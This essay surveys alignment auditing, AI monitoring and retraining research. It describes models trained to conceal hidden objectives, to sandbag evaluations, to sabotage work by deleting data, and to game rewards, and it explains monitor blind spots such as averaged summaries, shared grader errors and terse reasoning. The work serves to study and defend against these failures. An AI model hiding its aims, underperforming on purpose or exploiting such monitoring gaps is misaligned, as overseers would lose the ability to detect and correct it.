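An auditor tries to find out what objective a model is pursuing, usually without knowing in advance which unintended objective or behaviour to look for. A red team looks for inputs that make the model fail, and it finds a behaviour such as deleting records only if somebody thinks to check for it. The objective matters because a model can give good answers for a bad reason and stop giving them when circumstances change. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* similarly distinguishes checking whether a model's outputs appear benign from understanding whether it reaches them "for the right reason".

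Auditors and red teams share many techniques, and both rely heavily on talking to the model. But an auditor may also search the training data, examine the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text), or train a copy of the model further to see what the copy learns unusually fast.

### A model trained to please reward models

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether an audit can uncover a model's hidden objective. They gave a version of Anthropic's model Claude the undesirable objective of doing whatever reward models rate highly, even where people would prefer something else. They then asked other researchers to find that objective.

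*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original researchers trained this objective into the model. They first trained it on synthetic documents that attributed 52 fictional biases to reward models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* gives the example of a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it suits the dish. The researchers then used example responses and reinforcement learning to make the model act on the biases, but left five of them out of this stage to test whether the model would exploit those as well.

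The researchers also trained the model to hide its objective. One of the invented biases gave it a further reason to do so: reward models supposedly give extremely low scores to any answer that admits their biases might affect a model's behaviour. A model that pursues high scores therefore has to avoid admitting this.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had its weights and a sample of its training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed despite extensive efforts. This is good evidence that access matters, but it comes from only four teams and one model. It also doesn't show whether the successful teams needed the weights or the data more, because all three had both.

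The training data made the auditing task easier. Marks (2025) concedes in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that some of the documents more or less state what is wrong with the model, so an auditor who finds one immediately understands most of the problem. Natural training data would rarely contain such a direct description, although it might contain many examples of the behaviour.

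Researchers also found evidence inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features people can often interpret. According to VentureBeat, some features related to the model's hidden objective were active even when it responded to innocuous questions.

Another method exploited a gap in the training. The model had learned not to reveal its hidden objective when it answered as the assistant, but it could also write the user's next message, and those messages sometimes revealed the objective. They did so in 1.2 per cent of samples, compared with 11.4 per cent when the researchers had the model continue a text that described the assistant in the third person. Even at 1.2 per cent, 100 samples have about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one revealing message, though the auditor still has to notice it.

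These two methods almost never worked on the Llama version that Sheshadri and colleagues built, once they had trained it to conceal its objective. A sparse autoencoder that had not been trained on the model's special training data still produced a useful feature. It was active when the model exploited a bias, for example by recommending a film or adding unnecessary decimals, and when it processed the documents that described the biases. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical subjects, and the researchers don't know whether it would have led an auditor to the hidden objective.

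### Evidence that the reward function never had

A reward function usually scores one piece of work at a time. A recipe with chocolate in it is harmless, so a grader who sees only that recipe cannot detect the problem. An auditor can see it by comparing hundreds of answers, or by reading the documents from which the model learned what graders like.

The company with the missing customer records could benefit in the same way. An auditor could sort the agent's practice runs by score and find that the best-scoring runs left the fewest records in the database. She might be no better at judging harm than the reviewer who approved the tidy table, but her recognition rate, *r*, would be higher because she has evidence he lacked.

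An audit helps less when a judge sees everything and still can't recognise the harm, which was Wei Dai's worry. In that case, it helps only if the data or the activations reveal the objective in a form that is easier to judge than its results. For example, almost anyone can evaluate the statement "This model deletes records to raise its score", even someone who would have approved every table.

### Agents as auditors

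Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three AI agents that can repeat a game as often as researchers like, each time with no knowledge of earlier attempts.

The first, an investigator, played the same game as Marks and colleagues' human teams. It could talk to the model, analyse training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. It found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions, and often settled on an early hypothesis and stopped looking. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. The interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data by meaning helped most. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent,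 so both percentages may overstate its ability.

Another agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named. In 88 per cent of runs, its tests distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't, and most of the failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent held hundreds of exploratory conversations without knowing what to look for. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read many possibly worrying transcripts to find them.

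Testing an auditing method on one model with one hidden behaviour is a narrow basis for judging it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and presenting code that works only on the test cases as a complete solution to an impossible programming problem. The researchers instilled each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a stronger or a weaker method, which gives four models for each behaviour.

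An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table gives its overall success rate with some of these tools.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Helper model that writes many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0 per cent |
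| Helper model that gets the audited model to write users' messages | 53.2 per cent |
| Helper model that supplies the first words of the audited model's answers | 51.6 per cent |
| None | 35.5 per cent |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9 per cent |
| Changes to the activations meant to make answers more honest | 22.3 per cent |

The three most successful tools didn't need access to the model's internals, but they did depend on the helper. Without it, the same techniques succeeded 34.5 to 35 per cent of the time, no better than ordinary chat. The investigator often neglected tools it had to operate itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, it never used that tool.

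In one successful case, the audit found a trigger that the auditor would not have guessed. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, which ordinary chat rarely exposed. When the helper had such a model write users' messages, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

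The investigator also failed in some cases where it had the evidence. Petri's summaries of one model directly described the model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but the investigator misread this as flattery. For the model that cheated on programming problems, a sparse autoencoder found features connected with the format of competitive programming questions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Activation changes meant to make models honest also misled the investigator, because they often made models admit to faults they did not have.

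How researchers trained a model mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and 22.2 per cent for models that learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. On the second group, which was harder to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most did worse. A developer who tested a tool only on the easier models would have far too much confidence in it.

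The scoring was also generous. A run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counted as a success, because a program could compare the guesses with the answer. In a real audit, somebody would have to investigate all ten.

### Finding the guilty model among innocent ones

A penetration tester can prove she succeeded by showing her client the forbidden file she read, but an auditor's success is harder to prove. The auditor can often reproduce a behaviour, but the objective behind it remains an interpretation, and a model may behave strangely without pursuing any particular objective. In an auditing game, the organisers know the model's objective and can tell the auditor whether she is right, but nobody can confirm her answer for a new model.

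The auditor in an auditing game is also likely to know that there is a hidden objective to find. Suppose an audit flags 80 per cent of models that have a hidden objective and 10 per cent of those that don't. If half the models in a game have one, about 89 per cent of flagged models will have one. If only one model in 100 does, as might be true outside the laboratory, the figure falls to about 7 per cent. The audit's error rates are the same in both cases, but its findings need much more checking in the second.

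Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included innocent models for this reason in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, which may lead a developer to think a model is less dangerous than it is. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests. The other three did not sandbag but could have harmless oddities that might look suspicious, such as a fondness for double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

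After 160 hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. They then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models further. Training on a single correct worked example restored the sandbaggers' full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, and in the end the investigators classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers can remove sandbagging more reliably than they can detect it. They also warn that their sandbaggers may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms because of a goal it developed in training.

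Anthropic's own procedure did much better on an easier version of the problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two models that had no such training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly, which would happen about one time in 32 by guessing.

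The automated auditor alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recognised most of the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. Averages can easily hide rare misbehaviour. If ten transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 for misbehaviour instead of 1, the average rises by less than 0.05. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

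In one transcript, an employee without the necessary authority pressed a saboteur model to release another AI model to the public. The saboteur correctly refused, and a reward function that scored only its action would have given it the maximum reward. In its written reasoning, however, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether the request was a test.

Treutlein and colleagues did not train these models to hide what they were doing, and they leave for future work the problem of models that recognise an audit and behave well during it. The comparison models were also more erratic than the Claude models Anthropic releases, which made the researcher's task harder. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out from their average scores alone.

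### Planted objectives and natural ones

All these success rates come from models that researchers altered on purpose. Marks defends the practice because the researchers know what objective they planted. Researchers can check whether a reported problem is real in any model, but they can measure how many problems the auditors missed only when they planted the problems themselves.

This is a sound argument for using planted cases, but it doesn't show that natural ones are similar. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the AuditBench models had narrow extra training, which changes a small and readable part of a model's internal workings. An objective that developed gradually during ordinary reinforcement learning might be more diffuse and harder to find. But researchers worked hard to make some planted models hide their planted behaviour, while a model that developed an unwanted behaviour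 by accident may show it openly, as METR found with cheating on its tests. Planted cases are therefore probably easier to detect than natural ones in some ways and harder in others.

Commenting on Marks's essay, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt was most worried that test models would differ from the dangerous cases. Talking to current models works very well because they are bad at concealing an aim consistently, but he didn't expect it to work on the systems that concerned him most, so improving scores on today's test models might favour the wrong methods. Richard Ngo went further and argued that a bad measure of progress is worse than none, because it leads people astray. Marks agreed about bad measures but thought the success rate of auditing agents could become a good measure if researchers built better and more varied test models. He said it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence kept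 coming from planted cases.

Some evidence comes from natural behaviour. Anthropic has used auditing agents on Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has worked with OpenAI to use them to look for reward hacking. The agents found real and sometimes unexpected behaviours, but nobody can calculate their success rate without knowing what they missed.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a method on both planted and natural cases. The auditor trains a copy of the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but changes only a random fraction *p* of the parameters that such training would normally adjust. She then measures how strongly the copy shows the behaviour, *e*(*p*), and compares this with a copy that had the full training:

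*R* = *e*(*p*) / *e*(1).

If *R* is close to 1, the limited training was nearly enough, which suggests that the model already had the behaviour. If *R* is close to 0, the model probably had to learn it from scratch. If the fraction is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the two cases look the same.

The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were based on, even though the examples were only related to the hidden behaviours. Kane and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available model, as a natural case. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made it claim to have run code it had not run, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5 per cent of the parameters, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This agrees with the search, although a model might also learn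 anger and drug advice slowly because it had been carefully trained against them.

The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, which is a considerable advantage over searching for prompts. But she must suspect the behaviour before she can collect examples of it, and Marks says forming the right hypothesis is almost all the work of an audit. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

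Marks suggests another way to test auditors on natural problems. Researchers could give them a model that has already been released to the public, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users, and see whether they find the faults that users found. Users' reports would provide a list of faults to check the auditors' findings against, but the list would leave out any fault that nobody had recognised.

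## What monitoring adds to the reward signal

Users usually discover a fault after it has affected them. A monitor may detect it earlier, because it examines a system's actions or reasoning while the system runs. Monitors can be people, simple programs or other language models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a monitor for all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, and this monitor requires significant computing power. A reward function changes how a model tends to behave, whereas a monitor produces alarms, so its benefit depends on how people or software respond.

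### One deletion, from log to response

Suppose the company with the missing records puts its agent back to work, and the agent sends the database a command to delete 40 incomplete records. Software around the agent logs the request, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts), the command and the database's response. OpenAI uses similar material to monitor its own coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor has access to the whole conversation, including the chain of thought and everything that passes between the model and its tools.

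A second language model then scores the log. LLMBase reports that OpenAI's internal monitor does this within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction, and gives the behaviour a category and a severity level. The category for the 40 deletions might be "destructive change that nobody requested". If the severity passes a threshold set by the developers, the system raises an alarm and a person reviews the log. At OpenAI, the reviewers come from the Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also ranks problems by priority. It pages the security team about the most urgent ones, and staff can stop the agent's work.

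The company's reviewer would compare the command with the request, see that nobody had asked for deletions, stop the agent and restore the records. She might also look for the cause. IT Brief UK describes a case in which OpenAI's instructions to an agent had encouraged the unwanted behaviour. After OpenAI reworded them, similar incidents became rarer but did not stop. The reviewer's company could also penalise behaviour that triggers alarms in further training, though this may change what the monitor can detect later.

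A monitor that reports half an hour after the work ends cannot prevent the deletions and can only shorten the time before somebody restores the backup. OpenAI's monitor for external use runs alongside the agent and can automatically pause or end a conversation when it detects a potentially severe problem. In some products, the user can then read an explanation, review the agent's actions and decide whether to resume. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can still happen before the monitor intervenes. AINews reports that OpenAI's long-term plans include checking actions before they run.

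How customers connect to GPT-6 Astra also affects what the monitor can do. Some requests arrive with nothing linking them to earlier ones. The monitor can send an alert about such a request, but it cannot assemble the full history or pause the conversation.

### Looking more often and seeing more

Developers usually score a model's practice runs and stop scoring once they deploy it. Without a monitor, the inspection rate, *q*, may therefore be close to zero for harm that occurs after deployment. A monitor can make it much higher. IT Brief UK reports that less than 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's internal coding traffic escapes monitoring, mostly in bespoke or local setups. But *q* is measured over harmful cases only, and unusual setups may produce a disproportionate share of them.

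Like an auditor, a monitor can also raise the recognition rate, *r*, with evidence that the grader lacked, such as a list of deleted records. Some of that evidence may arise only after the practice run ends, such as a complaint a week later from a customer whose account has vanished.

Suppose the original reviewers examine 10 per cent of harmful cases and recognise 20 per cent of those:

| Change | Inspection rate (*q*) | Recognition rate (*r*) | Harmful cases detected |
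|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 per cent | 20 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Examine every case | 100 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Add the list of deletions | 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 9 per cent |
| Do both | 100 per cent | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |

In this example, examining every case helps more than having better evidence, but only because the reviewers already recognised some of the harm. A monitor that approved every tidy table would add nothing, even if it examined every case.

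Developers also have to decide what the monitor should look for. Security engineers faced this choice decades ago with intrusion detection, the practice of searching a computer system's records for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson distinguishes two strategies. Signature detection looks for behaviour that somebody has already described as undesirable. Anomaly detection looks for anything unusual for a particular user or machine, and it may catch abuses of legitimate access that are hard to write into a policy.

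Anomaly detection might miss harmful deletions by an agent that has permission to delete records and whose training has made deletion normal. Early anomaly detectors learned what was normal from past behaviour, so one that learned from this agent's own logs might ignore deletions and flag a repair instead. It would work better if it learned from how the company's staff used to maintain the database.

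### A hundred harmful actions in ten million

As with audits, even a very accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose an agent takes 10 million actions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It finds 99 harmful actions and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real.

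More generally, let *b* be the share of actions that are harmful, *t* the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is

*bt* / [*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*].

When *b* is tiny, the false-alarm rate, *f*, largely determines the result. If the monitor caught only 70 per cent of harmful actions instead of 99 per cent, the share of real alarms would fall from about 1 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Reducing the false-alarm rate makes far more difference:

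| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 10,000 | 1 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 1,000 | 9 per cent |
| 0.001 per cent | 100 | 50 per cent |
| 0.0001 per cent | 10 | 91 per cent |

Axelsson made this calculation for a small computer network that produced a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if a detector flagged all of those records, its false-alarm rate had to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be real. Several of the detectors whose published results he examined had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than his target, although the best came close to it.

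He was also concerned about the person who answers the alarms. Studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. Nobody had run the equivalent experiment in computer security, so his standard for a tolerable alarm was partly a guess. At five minutes each, one reviewer would also need about 21 working weeks to check the 10,000 or so alarms in the example, nearly all of them false. If she had time for a tenth of them and picked at random, she would find about ten of the 99 harmful actions, even though the monitor had examined every action.

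A second check can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose another reviewer, human or machine, examines every alarm, keeps 90 per cent of the real ones and dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones. About 89 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. OpenAI uses two stages in its separate system for detecting human misuse of GPT-6 Astra. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model decides whether to block it. A second stage helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues for studying false alarms as closely as real ones, which could help developers learn why their monitors make these mistakes.

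OpenAI seems to have kept the number of alarms manageable. According to AINews, its internal monitor reviewed tens of millions of coding trajectories, records of an agent's successive steps, in about five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alarms of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day, and none reached the highest level. If a conversation corresponds roughly to a trajectory, the false-alarm rate at the moderate level was below 0.01 per cent. Many of the alarms came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, so the total is a poor measure of how often the agents misbehaved. Setting a high threshold can also keep the alarm rate low, but it causes the monitor to miss more harm.

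### Blind spots that the grader and the monitor share

Suppose the grader in training misses 10 per cent of harmful cases and the monitor also misses 10 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent, escapes both. But if the monitor misses 80 per cent of what the grader missed, 8 per cent escapes both. The monitor's overall miss rate can be the same in either situation, as these counts for 1,000 harmful cases show:

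| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the grader | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by the monitor in total | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by the monitor but caught by the grader | 90 | 20 |
| Missed by both | 10 | 80 |

This means that testing can favour the worse monitor. A developer might test each monitor on the 900 cases that the grader caught, because those are already labelled harmful. The monitor with independent mistakes would catch 90 per cent of them, and the one that shares the grader's blind spots would catch 98 per cent. The developer would then choose the second monitor, even though it lets eight times as many cases through.

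Training makes the overlap matter more. If training eliminates the behaviour that the grader penalised, most of the harm that remains after deployment will be of kinds the grader missed. The first monitor catches 90 per cent of those cases and the second catches 20 per cent. A developer who expects the second monitor to catch 90 per cent of harm in use, because it did so across a mixed set of tests, will greatly overestimate it.

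*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines the same problem across alignment techniques. It starts from defence in depth, which means using several protections so that safety is maintained when some of them fail. If ten protections each have a one in 10 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in 10 billion. If their failures coincide perfectly, the chance is still one in 10, which is worse than a single protection with a one in 100 chance of failing.

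Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make a technique fail. Four may fail if judging work is not much easier than doing it. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback, a version that uses another model's feedback, and debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Six of the seven may fail if a model generalises from its alignment training in dangerous ways. Representation engineering, which changes the activations associated with concepts such as honesty, has rather different weaknesses from debate, so they think the two might work well together.

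Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. They identify whether a technique is prone to a failure but don't estimate how often two techniques fail on the same case, so a developer can't use the analysis to judge whether the overlap is nearer 10 or 80 per cent. They also leave monitoring out of the comparison, although they consider it a promising addition because it differs from training.

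The difference between a monitor and a grader may be smaller than it seems if both are versions of the same model, work from the same table and follow the same written standard of good work. Both would then probably approve the same deletions. Giving the monitor the database log should reduce this overlap more than giving it stricter instructions would, because the log contains evidence the grader never had.

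Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a less reliable technique if its failures differ from those of the others. The earlier numbers support this. A monitor that misses 40 per cent of harmful cases, independently of the grader, lets 4 per cent escape both, whereas the monitor that shares mistakes with the grader misses only 10 per cent overall but lets 8 per cent escape both.

### Known answers and disputed ones

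A monitor for harmful outcomes is fairly easy to test. The company can copy its database, have an agent delete records from the copy in 200 different situations, and see which deletions raise an alarm. It can confirm each deletion by checking the copy. A red team can also search for deletions that the monitor misses, and any it finds are clearly failures, because the records are gone and no alarm went off.

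A misalignment classifier, which judges whether an agent knowingly acted against its instructions, is much harder to test. Suppose the agent's reasoning includes the sentence "These are real customers, but deleting them will lower the count", and the agent then deletes them. Most people would call that knowing misconduct. Without that sentence, the agent might have mistaken the customers for duplicates. If the classifier passes this second transcript, nobody can tell whether it made an error. Testers looking for its mistakes will tend to collect ambiguous cases like this one, because it flags the clear ones.

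Reading the transcript more carefully may not help, because two agents could produce identical transcripts, one by mistake and the other on purpose. The correct verdict then depends on something outside the text. OpenAI describes a similar difficulty with sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. If a model does poor safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it was sandbagging or lacked the ability.

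It is hard to establish that an agent deliberately failed a single task. Developers can sometimes more easily measure whether, over hundreds of runs, the agent does worse on safety research than on other work that people find equally difficult. They can check a monitor for that gap against a known answer, but the monitor needs many runs before it can detect anything.

Developers can set a misalignment classifier's threshold so that it flags a chosen share of real traffic, then read the flagged transcripts to see how many seem justified. Finding the misconduct it missed takes far more reading. If one unflagged transcript in 100,000 contains misconduct, they would have to read 100,000 on average to find one. They can instead test the classifier on misconduct that people have already noticed, such as METR's examples of models tampering with scoring code, but this leaves out whatever nobody noticed.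 They can also invent examples, though these may not resemble what real agents do. A classifier can still be useful for collecting clear cases from actual use, but its detection rate on test cases is weak evidence that misconduct is absent.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's comparison of its internal monitor with its staff. LLMBase reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported, as well as others. This is encouraging, because it shows that the monitor was at least as good as the existing reporting channel. But employees can report only what they recognise, so a monitor that missed everything they miss could still flag every interaction they reported.

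### How much a model's reasoning reveals

Chain of thought could help with some of these ambiguous cases, since it may include the reason for a deletion as well as the command. Korbak and colleagues (2025) called it a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. OpenAI later measured how much its own models' reasoning reveals.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how well a model's behaviour can be monitored, and reported that monitoring its reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In these tests, one model performs a task and a second, the monitor, answers a question about the first model's behaviour. In some tests, the first model receives a hint and the monitor must judge whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, the monitor must identify which steps the model took on a problem with few valid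 solutions, or judge whether its work has a property that the researchers can check, such as reward hacking in a program.

The main score multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor flags by the share of negative cases that it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it flags all the negative cases too. The score does not depend on how common the behaviour is, so the monitor with 10,000 false alarms would score about 0.99, although only 1 per cent of its alarms are real. A high score therefore shows that the monitor can tell the cases apart, but a developer needs to know how rare the harm is before deciding how much to trust an alarm.

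For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the monitor three different amounts of evidence and compared the results with those for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the monitor has besides the task | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Chain of thought, actions and outputs | Lower at most lengths |

Overall, monitors with access to reasoning still did substantially better than monitors without it. The last row matters most in practice because OpenAI's deployed monitor uses all three kinds of evidence.

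Much of the decline comes from GPT-6 Astra writing shorter chains of thought than its predecessor and more often leaving them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in several tests. The model may write less partly because it needs less written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute measured how difficult a mathematics problem each model could solve without any written reasoning, expressed as a time horizon, and found 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer a setting that turns the reasoning off, but a model that can do more without writing leaves a monitor with less to examine.

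Some behaviour remained hard to monitor even with longer reasoning. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent justification. In a set of impossible programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol described its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while GPT-6 Astra often described similar workarounds as ordinary code reorganisation. OpenAI notes that this need not be deliberate concealment. It still makes monitoring harder, because the monitor has to recognise a workaround from a description that would also fit honest work.

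The improvement for monitors without access to reasoning is partly real. In two sets of questions, GPT-6 Astra's final answers mentioned the influence of a hint more often, so a reader could see it without the chain of thought. OpenAI attributes some of the other gains to imperfections in the tests. The answer key was sometimes doubtful in a test about asking users for permission, where the monitor and the grader occasionally disagreed about which file operation had needed it.

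These findings make another OpenAI result for the same model harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. As with the cheating that METR observed, the model may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have recognised less of its misbehaviour. The second explanation could account for the whole drop only if the monitor had become about half as likely to recognise such behaviour. That seems unlikely, because highly destructive actions are often obvious even without the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's other tests also found the newer model better at respecting limits. But a loss of recognition would be hardest to notice for subtle misconduct.

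OpenAI says that monitorability has decreased, and that if later models show similar declines, it will probably soon have much less confidence in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviour with its current monitors. Its concern rests largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and in those tests too GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI released the model because its alignment tests gave better results than before, and it describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection. It says of the model's underlying alignment, "There is no substitute for this." It also promises not to accept a further decline beyond an unspecified limit without new ways to demonstrate that alignment carries over to new situations.

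One alternative is to monitor a model's activations, so that detection relies less on what the model writes. OpenAI already does this to detect human misuse in some higher-risk settings. When the activations suggest that GPT-6 Astra is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it. OpenAI has to retrain its activation classifiers for each model. A similar classifier for the company's agent would need to learn from examples of harmful deletions, which the reviewer who approved every tidy table could not supply.

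## What happens when caught behaviour is trained away

Suppose customers' complaints and comparisons with the backup turn up 300 harmful deletions, which give the company the examples it needs for such a classifier. The obvious next step is to retrain the agent with a penalty for deletions like these. As with METR's cheating rates, fewer alarms afterwards would not prove that the agent was deleting fewer records.

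### A patch and a round of retraining

When a software bug caused the deletions, a programmer could fix it by restoring the missing condition in one command. She could compare the old code with the new, explain why the command no longer removes the wrong records, and confirm that the rest of the program is unchanged. Patches sometimes introduce new faults, but she would know which lines to check first.

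A language model's tendency to delete incomplete records comes from a vast number of parameters rather than a single line of code, and those parameters also produce the rest of its behaviour. Further training adjusts many of them slightly until the penalised behaviour becomes less likely. The same adjustments may change how the agent treats duplicates, how it describes its work and when it asks for permission. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, warn that fixing one alignment failure can worsen another. Their example is consistency training, which researchers have used against flattery and jailbreaks but can also reinforce misaligned tendencies a model already has.

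Training can also spread bad behaviour. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning in settings that reward cheating can produce unintended goals as well as cheating. If behaviours are linked like this, penalising one kind of cheating might discourage others, but a developer would have to test for that.

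A patch also removes a flaw even if nobody triggers it again, whereas a penalty acts only on behaviour that appears during training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a 2024 finding by Hubinger and colleagues that behaviour planted to appear only in response to a trigger could survive standard safety training, leaving models that looked safe when tested.

### Where the probability goes

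Making one behaviour less likely makes others more likely, because the probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent. The company hopes that repairs will replace deletions, but training reinforces whichever behaviour scores best.

Suppose that before retraining, the agent repairs an incomplete record in 50 per cent of cases, deletes it openly in 40 per cent, and deletes it without reviewers noticing in 10 per cent. A repair scores 1 and an open deletion scores −1. An unnoticed deletion scores 2, because reviewers prefer the tidier table.

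Developers often limit how far training can move a model from its earlier behaviour. They measure the change by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge, and they subtract β times this divergence from the average score. The best policy under this combined objective has a known form. If π₀(*a*) is the original probability of action *a* and *R*(*a*) is its score, the new probability is

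π(*a*) = π₀(*a*) × e^(*R*(*a*)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β lets training move the agent further:

| Training | Repairs | Open deletions | Unnoticed deletions | All deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 per cent | 40 per cent | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| β = 2 | 62 per cent | 18 per cent | 20 per cent | 38 per cent |
| β = 0.5 | 40 per cent | 1 per cent | 59 per cent | 60 per cent |
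| β = 0.25 | 8 per cent | Almost none | 92 per cent | 92 per cent |

A monitor that recognises only open deletions would detect fewer deletions in each successive row. Gentle retraining reduces the total number of deletions, but strong retraining nearly doubles it. This increase happens only because an unnoticed deletion scores more than a repair, the same condition that set the break-even detection rate earlier. If a repair scored higher, stronger training would produce more repairs.

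A real language model has far more than three options, and training does not reach the ideal policy exactly. But the same thing can happen when developers penalise what a model writes about its plans. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, who found that penalising models for revealing an intention to cheat in their reasoning encouraged them to hide that intention.

### A lie detector that helps to label answers

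The table doesn't show whether training against an imperfect detector makes a model honest or evasive in practice. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this at FAR AI in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using about 65,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer was truthful and the other directly contradicted information from earlier in the conversation. In one example, a company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations, and the app's log records that a glitch recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer admits this, while the deceptive one denies any incident and mentions that usage is up 12 per cent.

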